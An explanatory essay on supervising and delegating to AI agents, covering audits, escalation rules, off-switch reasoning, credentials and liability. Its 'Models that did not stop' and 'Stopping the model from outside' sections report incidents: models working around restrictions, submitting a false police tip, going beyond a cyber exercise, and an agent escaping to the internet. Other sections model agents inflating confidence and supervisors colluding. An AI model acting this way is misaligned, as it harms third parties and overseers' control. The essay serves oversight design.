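Airports deal with this by inserting false images of weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. The purchasing company could plant 20 faulty orders a month among the real ones and block them from reaching suppliers. If the reviewer catches 12, her catch rate is about 60%. If she also finds 6 real mistakes in 300 orders, the true number is probably closer to 10. This estimate assumes that the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the agent's own.

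None of these methods solves the problem of checking large volumes of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no literature on how to extend human oversight to the amount of code and experiments that AI systems now produce.

### Who checks the checker

An auditor is also an agent whose work the principal cannot fully see. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models supervisors who learn more by putting in more effort and who need a reward to do so. An auditor may also have a reason to please the party under examination. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) examines this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of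 factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. The auditors in this group became much more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

Outside reviews of AI developers do not yet have all of these protections. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that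 Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Because the reviewers had strong reasons to be lenient, their unfavourable judgement is more convincing than a favourable one would have been.

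METR had much wider access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to say so, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but cannot check METR's reasoning against the evidence that mattered most.

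## When the agent must ask, stop or give the task back

An audit may uncover a bad payment weeks after the money has gone. For some orders, the purchasing company would rather hear from the agent beforehand, so it needs escalation rules for when the agent must hand a decision back to a person. Baum and colleagues recommend that the principal set these conditions before the work starts, as part of the normative agenda.

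### When a question is worth its cost

Take the case that the company's first instructions did not cover, in which the only supplier with bolts in stock wants $4,800 in advance. Let p be the chance that paying is a mistake, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of interrupting a person. If the agent acts alone, the company's expected loss is pL. If the agent asks someone who always spots a mistake, the company loses only c. The agent should therefore ask when

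pL > c.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the supplier will keep the money and deliver nothing, so the expected loss, pL, is $240. Interrupting the purchasing manager costs $20 in time and lost concentration (c), so the agent should ask. If she catches only a fraction d of mistakes, asking saves an expected dpL, and the agent should ask when dpL > c. At d = 80%, asking saves $192, which is still more than $20.

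The same rule determines how confident an agent must be to act without asking. It should pay for these bolts without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below 20/(0.8 × 4,800), or about 0.5%. For a $50 box of washers, the limit is 50%. An agent that followed a single rule for both, such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure", would therefore ask pointless questions about washers and make risky payments for bolts.

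The cost of delay is also part of c. Suppose the assembly line will stop tonight without bolts, at a cost of $2,000, and the manager cannot answer until morning. Under the rule, the agent should then pay without waiting for an answer. A company that does not want this needs someone who can answer at night.

### What should trigger a question

The agent's estimate of p may be badly wrong, so some triggers should not depend on it. Stakes are the easiest to use, because the payment system can read the amount and the payment terms directly. Novelty matters because estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar cases. The company can list some signs of novelty, such as a first order from a supplier, and check for them in its own records. The agent's own uncertainty can cover cases the company did not foresee, such as two delivery notes that contradict each other, but the company has to rely on the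 agent to report it accurately.

Drift over many actions is harder to catch because each step may look fine. Suppose the agent must ask before accepting a price more than 5% above the last one it paid. If a supplier raises its price by 1% a week, the agent never asks, and after six months the company is paying about 30% more. If the rule instead compared each price with the one at the start, the agent would ask in the fifth week.

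OpenAI encountered a more serious version in a model built to work alone for long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Staff had told it to post some results only to the company's Slack, but it also published them on a public website because the benchmark's instructions said to.

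OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. It paused access, trained the model to retain its instructions, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated those they missed as low severity.

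### When approval becomes a reflex

Adding triggers can make supervision worse. Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 monthly orders meet a trigger, and those 100 contain 24 of the month's 30 mistakes. The manager gets about five questions a working day, reads each one properly and catches 80% of the 24 mistakes, or about 19. If the agent asked about every order, she would get 50 questions a day. If she then read them less carefully and caught only 20% of all 30 mistakes, she would stop 6.

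The 20% is invented, but a steep decline is realistic. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the share of testers who refused a dangerous command fell by more than two-thirds over a long session. The cost of a question therefore includes its effect on later answers. If each extra question leads the manager to miss $10 worth of mistakes elsewhere, c rises from $20 to $30, and the agent should ask less often.

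A manager who has approved the last 200 requests may have an agent that asks too often, or she may have stopped reading the requests. The company can find out which by planting a few faulty orders, and should do so before it removes any triggers.

### Management by exception and the stop cord

Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management, recommended in *Shop Management* (1903) that a manager receive only condensed reports that point out departures from the usual standard, a practice that became known as management by exception. Taylor wanted the manager to see unusually good results as well as bad ones. This is sensible for AI agents too, because a sudden 30% saving on steel may be a bargain or a sign that the agent is gaming its target.

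On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader. If the two of them cannot fix it before the car reaches a set point, the line stops. Most pulls don't stop the line, so workers can report a possible problem with little disruption.

Management by exception works without initiative from the worker, but it misses problems for which nobody set a standard. The cord can catch those problems if workers notice them and do not fear punishment for pulling it. An AI agent does not fear a supervisor, but training that rewards only finished tasks can also discourage it from stopping to report a problem. The purchasing company can use both methods by building fixed triggers into the payment system and giving the agent an easy way to set one order aside while it continues with the others.

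### When the agent reports its own confidence

Some systems let an agent act alone if it reports enough confidence and send everything else to a person. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent in such a system cannot fully achieve all of the following:

- helpfulness, meaning that it chooses the most valuable action;
- calibration, meaning that its reported confidence equals its true chance of success;
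- autonomy, meaning that it always acts without a person's approval.

The proof requires that the best action for some tasks has a chance of success below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the best way to get the bolts has an 80% chance of working. A helpful agent chooses it and a calibrated agent reports 80%, so the agent can't proceed without approval. It can achieve any two of the properties by giving up the third. It can ask for approval, exaggerate its confidence, or choose a safer but less useful action, such as a small order from a familiar supplier.

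Put this way, the result is almost obvious, and the company should be glad to give up autonomy on that order. More troubling is the incentive to exaggerate when training also rewards acting alone. Let t be the threshold, p the true chance of success and R the value of the task. If training gives accuracy, measured by the Brier score, the weight w_C and autonomy the weight w_A, exaggeration pays whenever

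w_A R > w_C (t − p)².

If w_A R is 1% of w_C, the agent gains by reporting 90% on every order with a true chance between 80% and 90%. Below 80%, it does better to report honestly. It therefore exaggerates just below the threshold, where exaggeration is hardest to notice. Halving the size of an exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of orders the company needs to detect it. A gentler approval rule would not easily solve this, because Lovén and colleagues also prove that a sharp threshold serves the principal best in a wide range of cases.

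An audit that compares an agent's reported confidence with its overall results can miss the cases a person should review. Suppose 900 orders each have a 99% chance of being right and 100 have a 79% chance. If the agent reports 97% confidence for every order, they all pass a 95% threshold for proceeding without review. On average 970 orders turn out right, which matches the reported confidence, even though the company wanted a person to check the 100 risky ones. To detect this, the company would have to compare confidence with results separately for each type of order, such as those from new suppliers.

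The two solutions are commitment and role separation. Both preserve helpfulness and calibration but give up full autonomy. They differ in what happens to tasks below the threshold and in how well they withstand bad incentives. To apply commitment, the purchasing company could decide in advance which orders go to a person and have the agent's developer give the agent equal credit for placing an order or handing it over. To separate the roles, the company could get the estimate from a second system that gains nothing when an order goes ahead. That system would need to see the same quotes as the agent, which adds to the cost.

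### The off-switch game

Escalation rules also assume that an agent will stop when told to. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked when an agent would have a reason to let itself be stopped. Their agent wants whatever its principal wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the principal decide.

Let U be the value of the action to the principal. Acting is worth E[U], the agent's expectation of that value, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a principal who knows what she wants will allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than E[U] or 0, and it is greater than both when the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

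Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the company wants an order, which would gain the company $300 if wanted and cost it $500 if not. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $500 = $60 on average. Waiting for the manager to decide is worth 0.7 × $300 = $210, because the manager would block an unwanted order. The agent therefore expects to do $150 better by leaving the switch alone.

The main objection is that this reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident and disappears when the agent is certain. If the manager sometimes makes mistakes, it disappears before the agent is certain. The last column below gives the manager's highest error rate at which waiting is still worthwhile, assuming she is as likely to block a good order as to allow a bad one.

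| Agent's confidence that the company wants the order | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a manager who is always right | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $60 | $210 | 42% |
| 95% | $260 | $285 | 8% |
| 99% | $292 | $297 | 1.7% |

Suppose the manager is wrong 5% of the time and tells the agent to stop. An agent that was 95% confident that it was right should now be only 50% confident, so it stops. An agent that was 99% confident should still be 84% confident, so it expects to gain by going ahead. This would be harmless if its confidence were justified. But if such agents were right only 70% of the time, ignoring the manager would cost the company $132 per order on average.

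One reply is to design agents that always remain uncertain about what people want, but an agent that learns from its principal will tend to become less uncertain over time. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) also shows that even an uncertain agent can have reason to ignore a shutdown command if its designers have given it a mistaken model of what people might want, because it may be uncertain about the wrong possibilities.

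In the game, asking permission and obeying a stop command are a single choice, but a company can separate them. When the agent is 99% confident, waiting gains at most $5, so it should not ask a question that takes $20 of the manager's time. It should still stop if she intervenes. The company can ensure this by letting her freeze the payment account herself, which works whatever the agent believes.

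### Taking back authority

Under US agency law, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, but may owe compensation for breaking that promise. The main exception is a power that protects someone else's interest, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's property after a default. The agent can also give the task back by renouncing its authority. Either step takes effect once the other side has notice of it.

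A principal who ends an agent's authority needs to tell the third parties who dealt with the agent as well as the agent, because apparent authority can outlast actual authority. In the English case *Summers v Solomon* (1857), the owner of a jeweller's shop had regularly paid for stock that his manager ordered from a supplier. The manager left, obtained more jewellery in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay because he had not told the supplier that the manager had gone.

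The purchasing company could face a similar claim after switching off its AI agent. If an order was already queued, a supplier may receive it the next day and reasonably treat it as genuine. The company should therefore cancel pending orders and notify its suppliers when it disables the agent's account.

### Models that did not stop

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting past a restriction on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company called most of the behaviour "persistence",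 in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

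Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A rule to ask before sending anything to an outsider would have covered this case, and software could have enforced it. A rule to ask only when unsure might not have helped, since a model can be quite sure that it knows how to fill in a form.

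Claude Mythos 5 had caused more serious trouble in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

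An agent may also recognise a reason to stop but continue anyway. When Anthropic investigated earlier break-ins by its models, it altered one transcript so that the target looked less like a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm had become more likely but kept attacking. In some of the original incidents, doubts did lead the models to try to stop, but a company cannot rely on that when a mistake would be serious.

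### Stopping the model from outside

Developers have responded partly by building stopping mechanisms that do not need the model's cooperation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after the October findings.

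Detecting a problem with an agent does not by itself stop the agent. On September 20, one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a training environment that should have prevented this. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. It continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert, until employees shut it down.

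OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping models. The system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails.

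The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job. If the employee on September 20 had decided to stop it when acknowledging the alert, such a system would have halted the agent about 16 minutes after its first contact. Nearly all of that time would have been spent detecting the problem and responding to the alert. A halt also cannot undo what an agent has already done, so a purchasing company that stops its agent still has to deal with the orders the agent has sent.

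Microsoft is trying to change what the model does when it meets an obstacle. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the company published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models in September. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements address the persistence that Anthropic described.

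Such a rule needs incentives that treat a justified failure as an acceptable result. If the purchasing company pays its vendor $1 for each completed order, the vendor loses money whenever its agent properly refuses one. If the company also pays $1 for each refusal, the vendor can hand back all the difficult orders and still collect its full fee. The company could instead pay for a refusal only when a reviewer agrees that the agent was right to stop. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models will follow the rule. It intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

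## Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent that cannot finish a task alone may delegate part of it. Suppose the purchasing company tells its agent to pay a reasonable price to a dependable supplier, because a late delivery stopped the assembly line last winter. The agent asks a second agent to find the cheapest dependable supplier, and the second asks a third to negotiate the lowest price it can, without mentioning dependability. The third agent may learn that the supplier is behind on its orders, but it has no reason to report this, and the company sees only the final order. If the bolts arrive late, every agent can truthfully say that it did roughly what it was asked.

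### How intent gets lost

Suppose a task is handed over five times, and each handover has a 0.95 probability of preserving the company's intent. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five preserve it is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the intent is changed in nearly one task in four even though each handover seems reliable.

The errors are probably not independent, because some instructions are harder to pass on than others. Suppose a handover preserves the intent of clear tasks 99% of the time and of ambiguous tasks 59% of the time. If 10% of tasks are ambiguous, the average for one handover is still 95%. The intent now survives all five handovers in about 86% of tasks, but in only 7% of ambiguous ones. This pattern is more likely when the agents are built on the same model, since they tend to misread the same instructions.

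The result can also drift from the original intent without any handover going plainly wrong. If five agents each add a 10% safety margin to an order for 100 bolts, the last one orders 161. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) expresses the gap between the last agent's objective and the original principal's welfare as the sum of the changes at each link, so changes in the same direction accumulate while opposite ones cancel out. The company should therefore compare the final order with its own needs, even if every step looked reasonable.

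### Who may appoint a subagent

Lawyers presume that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again, a rule they often quote in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*. The principal chose this agent, perhaps for its judgement, and did not choose anyone else. Section 2349 of the California Civil Code lets an agent delegate in four cases, unless the principal has specifically forbidden it:

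- the act is purely mechanical;
- the agent cannot do it, but the subagent lawfully can;
- delegating such powers is customary in that place;
- the principal has specifically authorised it.

A human buyer could have a clerk send an order but would normally need the principal's permission to let the clerk choose the supplier. For AI agents, custom may become the most important exception to this requirement. If vendors routinely split tasks among several agents, a company that hires a vendor will find it hard to argue that it never agreed to the practice.

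The Indian Contract Act of 1872 sets out who is responsible in each situation:

| Second agent's position | Who answers to the principal for its work | Can it bind the principal? |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent appointed with authority | The first agent | Yes |
| Subagent appointed without authority | The first agent | No |
| Agent named on the principal's behalf | The second agent itself | Yes |

In the Act's example for the last row, a landowner tells his solicitor to sell an estate by auction and to employ an auctioneer. The auctioneer becomes the landowner's own agent. The solicitor must choose the auctioneer with ordinary prudence, but is not responsible for the auctioneer's later mistakes.

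Legal systems differ on what an authorised subagent owes the principal. Under the Indian Contract Act, the subagent is responsible only to the agent who appointed it, except for fraud or wilful wrongdoing. The American Law Institute's restatement treats the subagent as an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, so it owes duties to both. The restatement also lets an agent appoint a subagent when the agent has only apparent authority to do so, so a principal's private ban on subagents may not protect it.

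These rules assume that the subagent is a person or a firm, so they are better suited to a vendor that hires another vendor than to a program that starts ten copies of itself. The purchasing company can avoid much of the uncertainty if its contract states whether the vendor may use other firms' agents and makes the vendor responsible for all of them.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Engineers use credentials that a holder can narrow but not widen, because a contract cannot stop an agent from giving its password to another agent. These credentials extend least privilege along the chain of delegation. If a credential permits a set of actions P and the holder adds a condition satisfied by the set C, the new credential permits only the actions in both sets, P ∩ C, which can never be larger than P.

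In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced a credential of this kind called a macaroon. Suppose the company's payment system has a secret key K, and a function H turns a key and a piece of text into a signature. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the signature to the key. The credential develops as follows:

1. The company issues a credential with the signature s₀ = H(K, "job 31, total up to $5,000").
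2. Its agent adds a condition and computes s₁ = H(s₀, "bolts only").
3. The agent adds another, s₂ = H(s₁, "total up to $800"), and gives a second agent the text and s₂, but not the earlier signatures.

The second agent can add a deadline by using s₂ as the next key. It cannot remove the $800 limit, because it would need s₁ to produce a valid signature without that limit. Adding "total up to $2,000" would not raise the limit, because the payment system recalculates the signatures from K and checks the order against every condition.

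Credentials that are narrow individually can still permit too much in combination. If the first agent authorizes ten subagents to spend $800 each, together they can spend $8,000, so the payment system also has to keep a running total for job 31. A subagent can also get around its own limit by asking the first agent to place a $3,000 order for it. If the first agent agrees without checking why the subagent wants the order, it becomes a confused deputy.

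Tomašev and colleagues propose separate limits on which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that can use a tool well may be a poor judge of who else should use it. They also propose cancelling credentials along the whole chain as soon as an agent behaves suspiciously. With macaroons, the company could cancel them by rejecting every order for job 31.

### Supervisors who keep quiet

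Narrowed permissions limit what a subagent can do, but someone still has to check what it did. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no contract with C and no access to its work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B check C's work and send A a signed report. A would then check B's own work and whether B verified C's work properly. At set points in a long chain, an agent would have to accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

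The paper does not test this proposal, which depends heavily on B. A signature proves who wrote a report, but not that the report is true. A second check may also add little if A and B tend to miss the same mistakes. If each catches 80% of C's mistakes, 4% get past both when their checks are independent, but 20% do when they miss exactly the same ones.

B may also have a reason to hide what it finds. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models this problem with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how easy the worker's job is. She can conceal this proof but cannot forge it. Suppose steel prices have fallen, so a company's buyer can meet his savings target without bargaining. If the company does not find out, the buyer avoids $1,000 worth of effort and the company loses $3,000 in savings. He would pay the supervisor up to $1,000 to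 keep quiet. The company can prevent this by paying her at least $1,000 for the proof, which leaves it up to $2,000 better off than if she had concealed it.

The company could also reduce the bribe the buyer is willing to pay by giving him less to gain from concealment, for example with a smaller bonus. But a smaller bonus gives him less reason to bargain, so the threat of collusion is costly even if nobody pays a bribe.

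AI agents may collude without a bribe or an agreement. If training rewards both the worker and the supervisor whenever a task is completed, both score better when the supervisor approves bad work. Rewarding the supervisor for every fault it reports would encourage it to invent faults, which Tirole's supervisor cannot do. The company could instead score the supervisor on a mixture of sound orders and orders with planted faults, and use a different model from the worker's so that the two are less likely to miss the same faults.

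### Several principals

Ferreira (2026) notes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that the party that assigns a subtask in a delegation chain may not be the ultimate principal. An agent can also serve several principals in parallel, which economists call common agency. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston published the standard analysis in 1986.

Suppose the production and finance departments share a purchasing agent. An audit of its work costs $600 and is worth $400 to each department, so neither will pay for it alone, even though it is worth $800 to them together. The departments may also give the agent conflicting incentives, with production rewarding full shelves and finance rewarding low spending. Giving one manager authority over the agent would help with both problems, provided the manager considers both departments' interests.

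When an agent acts for principals on opposite sides of a deal, the American Law Institute requires it to deal fairly and in good faith with each. The agent must tell each principal that it also acts for the other, and disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect that principal's judgement. A vendor whose software negotiates for both the purchasing company and a supplier could follow the same rule, whether or not a court would regard the vendor as their agent.

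More often, each principal has its own agent and the agents deal with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows that the principals can do badly even if every agent is perfectly loyal. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers its value to each car to 3 for the motorway or 0 for the beach road.

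Suppose each passenger's goals exactly match those of their car. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway, each passenger would get an average of 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games the loss from failing to cooperate can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the worst and ideal outcomes, even when every agent is loyal and competent.

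They also derive an upper limit on how far the principals fall short of their best joint outcome. With simplified symbols, it is

loss ≤ M + r[E + (1 − C)G] + R.

M measures how far the agents' preferences differ from those of their own principals. E is what the agents may lose through individual mistakes. G is the gap between the agents' best joint outcome and the worst stable outcome they could reach if each acted separately, and C is the share of that gap they close by cooperating. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals' units.

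The last term, R, allows for agents that cooperate perfectly but give their principals unequal weight. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and another is worth 4 to Ann and 8 to Ben. The second has the higher total, 12 against 10. If Ann's agent uses a scale twice as large, the totals become 20 for the first plan and 16 for the second, so the agents choose the first. Each agent still ranks the plans as its principal does, so testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

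In simulations of small random games, the principals did better on average as the agents became more aligned, more competent or better at cooperating. The model gives each principal exactly one agent, so it does not cover shared agents or chains of delegation. It would also be hard to apply to a real market, where nobody knows every possible outcome or what each is worth to everyone involved.

### How many agents one supervisor can manage

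The number of agents each supervisor can manage, called the span of control, determines how long the chain of delegation has to be. Suppose 1,000 agents need supervision. If each supervisor can manage ten, the company needs 111 supervisors and three handovers from top to bottom. If each can manage only five, it needs 251 supervisors and five handovers. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the original intent, and errors are independent, the chance that the intent reaches the bottom intact falls from 86% to 77%. Smaller groups are worthwhile only if closer supervision prevents more mistakes than the extra handovers cause.

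Tomašev and colleagues note that the best span of control depends on the task, and that software supervisors have limits too. They also apply the aviation concept of an authority gradient, a gap in status or expertise large enough to impede communication. At Tenerife in 1977, a flight engineer asked during take-off whether another airliner was clear of the runway. His captain said it was and continued, and the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

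A capable AI agent can similarly leave out details that a weaker subagent needs, and the subagent may go along with a request it should question. The company could require each subagent to state what might go wrong before it starts. This would help only if the delegating agent or a person had to respond.

Ray uses an economic model to ask how large a team of agents should be. The principal sees only the team's total output, mixed with random error, and pays each agent a bonus based on it. The agents dislike uncertain pay. Suppose the variance of the error grows with the square of the team size n. The best bonus, as a share of the value of output, is then

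b = 1/(1 + kn²),

where k combines the agents' dislike of risk, their cost of effort and the noise in the measurement. The best team size is 1/√k. If k is 0.01, the principal should use ten agents and a bonus of one half.

If noisier measurement raises k to 0.04, a principal who has to keep all ten agents should cut the bonus to one fifth. A principal who can change the team should reduce it to five agents and leave the bonus at one half, which earns 25% more profit than keeping all ten. Ray proves that the best bonus stays the same only if the variance grows as a power of team size. Otherwise the bonus changes, but less than it would with a fixed team.

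The result about bonuses is a weak guide to AI agents that receive no pay and may not dislike risk. The advice to use smaller teams depends on the variance of the noise growing faster than the team. If each agent added its own independent error, the variance would grow in proportion to the number of agents, and the model would set no limit on team size. Faster growth is plausible when agents build on one another's work, because it becomes hard to tell who caused a mistake, but Ray assumes it without testing it.

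### When an AI agent assigns work to people

AI agents can also pass work to people. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes a breast-screening system from the company Vara that assesses clear cases itself and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. The combination reduced the radiologist's workload and was more accurate than either alone. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems divided work better than people did, because people misjudged which tasks they were good at.

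An AI agent that delegates to a person faces some of the usual information problems in reverse. It has to judge the person's ability and workload, and it may not see what the person does. Experts interviewed by Guggenberger and colleagues warned that workers who fear replacement might give a system false data to make it perform worse. One expert thought people worried less about the consequences of ignoring an AI supervisor than of ignoring a human one.

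Workers may also have good reasons to disobey. Suppose the purchasing agent tells a warehouse worker to make room for 400 boxes of bolts in a corner where the roof leaks. The agent has no record of the leak, and the worker cannot tell whether the agent has accounted for it. If he can only mark the task "done" or "not done", the company will either get rusty bolts or record him as uncooperative. He needs a way to report the leak and a manager who can change the instruction.

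Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links algorithmic management in ride-hailing and logistics to stress and worse jobs. They suggest sending some tasks through a qualified person or to a group, so that workers do not deal only with software. Some experts in the interviews said that employers might instead not tell people when their instructions come from an AI system. That could reduce resistance, but workers who believe an instruction came from their manager will assume that the manager knows about the conditions on site.

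## Who answers when the delegated task goes wrong

If a chain of agents orders the wrong bolts, someone still has to bear the loss after the agents are stopped, and someone may owe an explanation to the people it affected. When the agent is human, the law often makes the principal pay even if the principal did nothing wrong.

### Why employers pay for their employees' mistakes

Suppose a company's delivery driver looks at his phone and hits a cyclist. The company has to compensate her, even if it chose him carefully, trained him well and banned phone use while driving. This rule, called vicarious liability or *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), covers wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job.

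Courts sometimes interpret the scope of employment broadly. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of a dry dock and flooded it. Nobody had asked him to do this, and it did not benefit the Coast Guard. The court still held the government liable because it regarded damage by returning sailors as a characteristic risk of running a ship.

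If the driver works for an independent courier firm, the company is usually not liable. The main test is whether the company can direct how the driver works, as an employer can, or can specify only the result. A company that hires a contractor may still be liable, for example, if it chose the contractor carelessly or the work is unusually dangerous. The distinction between employees and contractors matters much less for contracts, because anyone with authority to buy bolts for a company can bind it to the purchase.

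Economists justify the employer's liability partly by the fact that employees often cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a van driver can cut his annual chance of a $100,000 accident from 2% to 1% by driving more slowly, which takes time worth $400 a year to him. Slowing down is worthwhile because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm a year. But if the driver has only $5,000 in savings, he can't lose more than that, so slowing down saves him only $50 a year on average. An employer that owes the full $100,000 saves $1,000, so it has reason to pay him for the extra time, limit the van's speed or hire a better driver.

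Contractors often carry insurance and understand the risks of their work better than their clients do, so making them liable gives them reason to take care. This argument fails when the contractor has no money.

### When the agent is software

An AI agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and it owns nothing. It is like a driver without savings, which is a reason to make its principal liable. But it is closer to a contractor in how much control its principal has over it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a system that calls a fixed function, which its user controls, with an agent that decides whether, when and in what order to act. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "arrange a speaking slot". The user sets the goal but does not control the method. If the agent chooses a harmful method, the paper would place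 liability on the developer or deployer rather than automatically on the user.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt warns that a control test could encourage carelessness. If principals are less liable for agents they control less, a company can reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. He suggests considering each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it instead.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent sometimes misreads scanned drawings, which costs each of its vendor's 100 customers $2,000 a year. The vendor could fix the fault for $50,000 and prevent $200,000 of losses in the first year. Each customer would have to spend $5,000 a year checking drawings to save $2,000, so it would not check them. If liability depends on the ability to prevent harm, the vendor should therefore be liable. By the same test, the customer should be liable if the agent buys from a supplier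 that only the customer knew to be unreliable. If the vendor is a small firm that could not pay for a serious accident, Kolt's two considerations may favor holding different parties liable.

Kolt finds agency law more useful for deciding when someone should be liable. Under the American Law Institute's restatement, a principal is liable for wrongful acts it authorised or later ratified, and for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt would apply a similar rule to companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. He is unsure whether limiting liability to foreseeable harm, as the law usually does, suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. He also warns that if the law expected more care from specialised agents, as it does from human specialists, well-resourced developers might stop building them and leave the market to less careful firms.

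Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to applying agency law directly to AI agents. Software can't consent to a relationship or fear a penalty, and the more independence courts attribute to it, the more easily companies can blame their "agents". Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and make the companies behind the agents responsible for their products.

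One of those harms falls on the other party to a deal, such as a seller. A human agent who conceals the principal's identity becomes personally bound by the contract, so the seller has someone to sue and the agent has a reason to disclose the principal. A seller dealing with an AI agent has no such protection. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to treat disclosure of the principal as part of an agent's honesty.

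### Whether the user is really the principal

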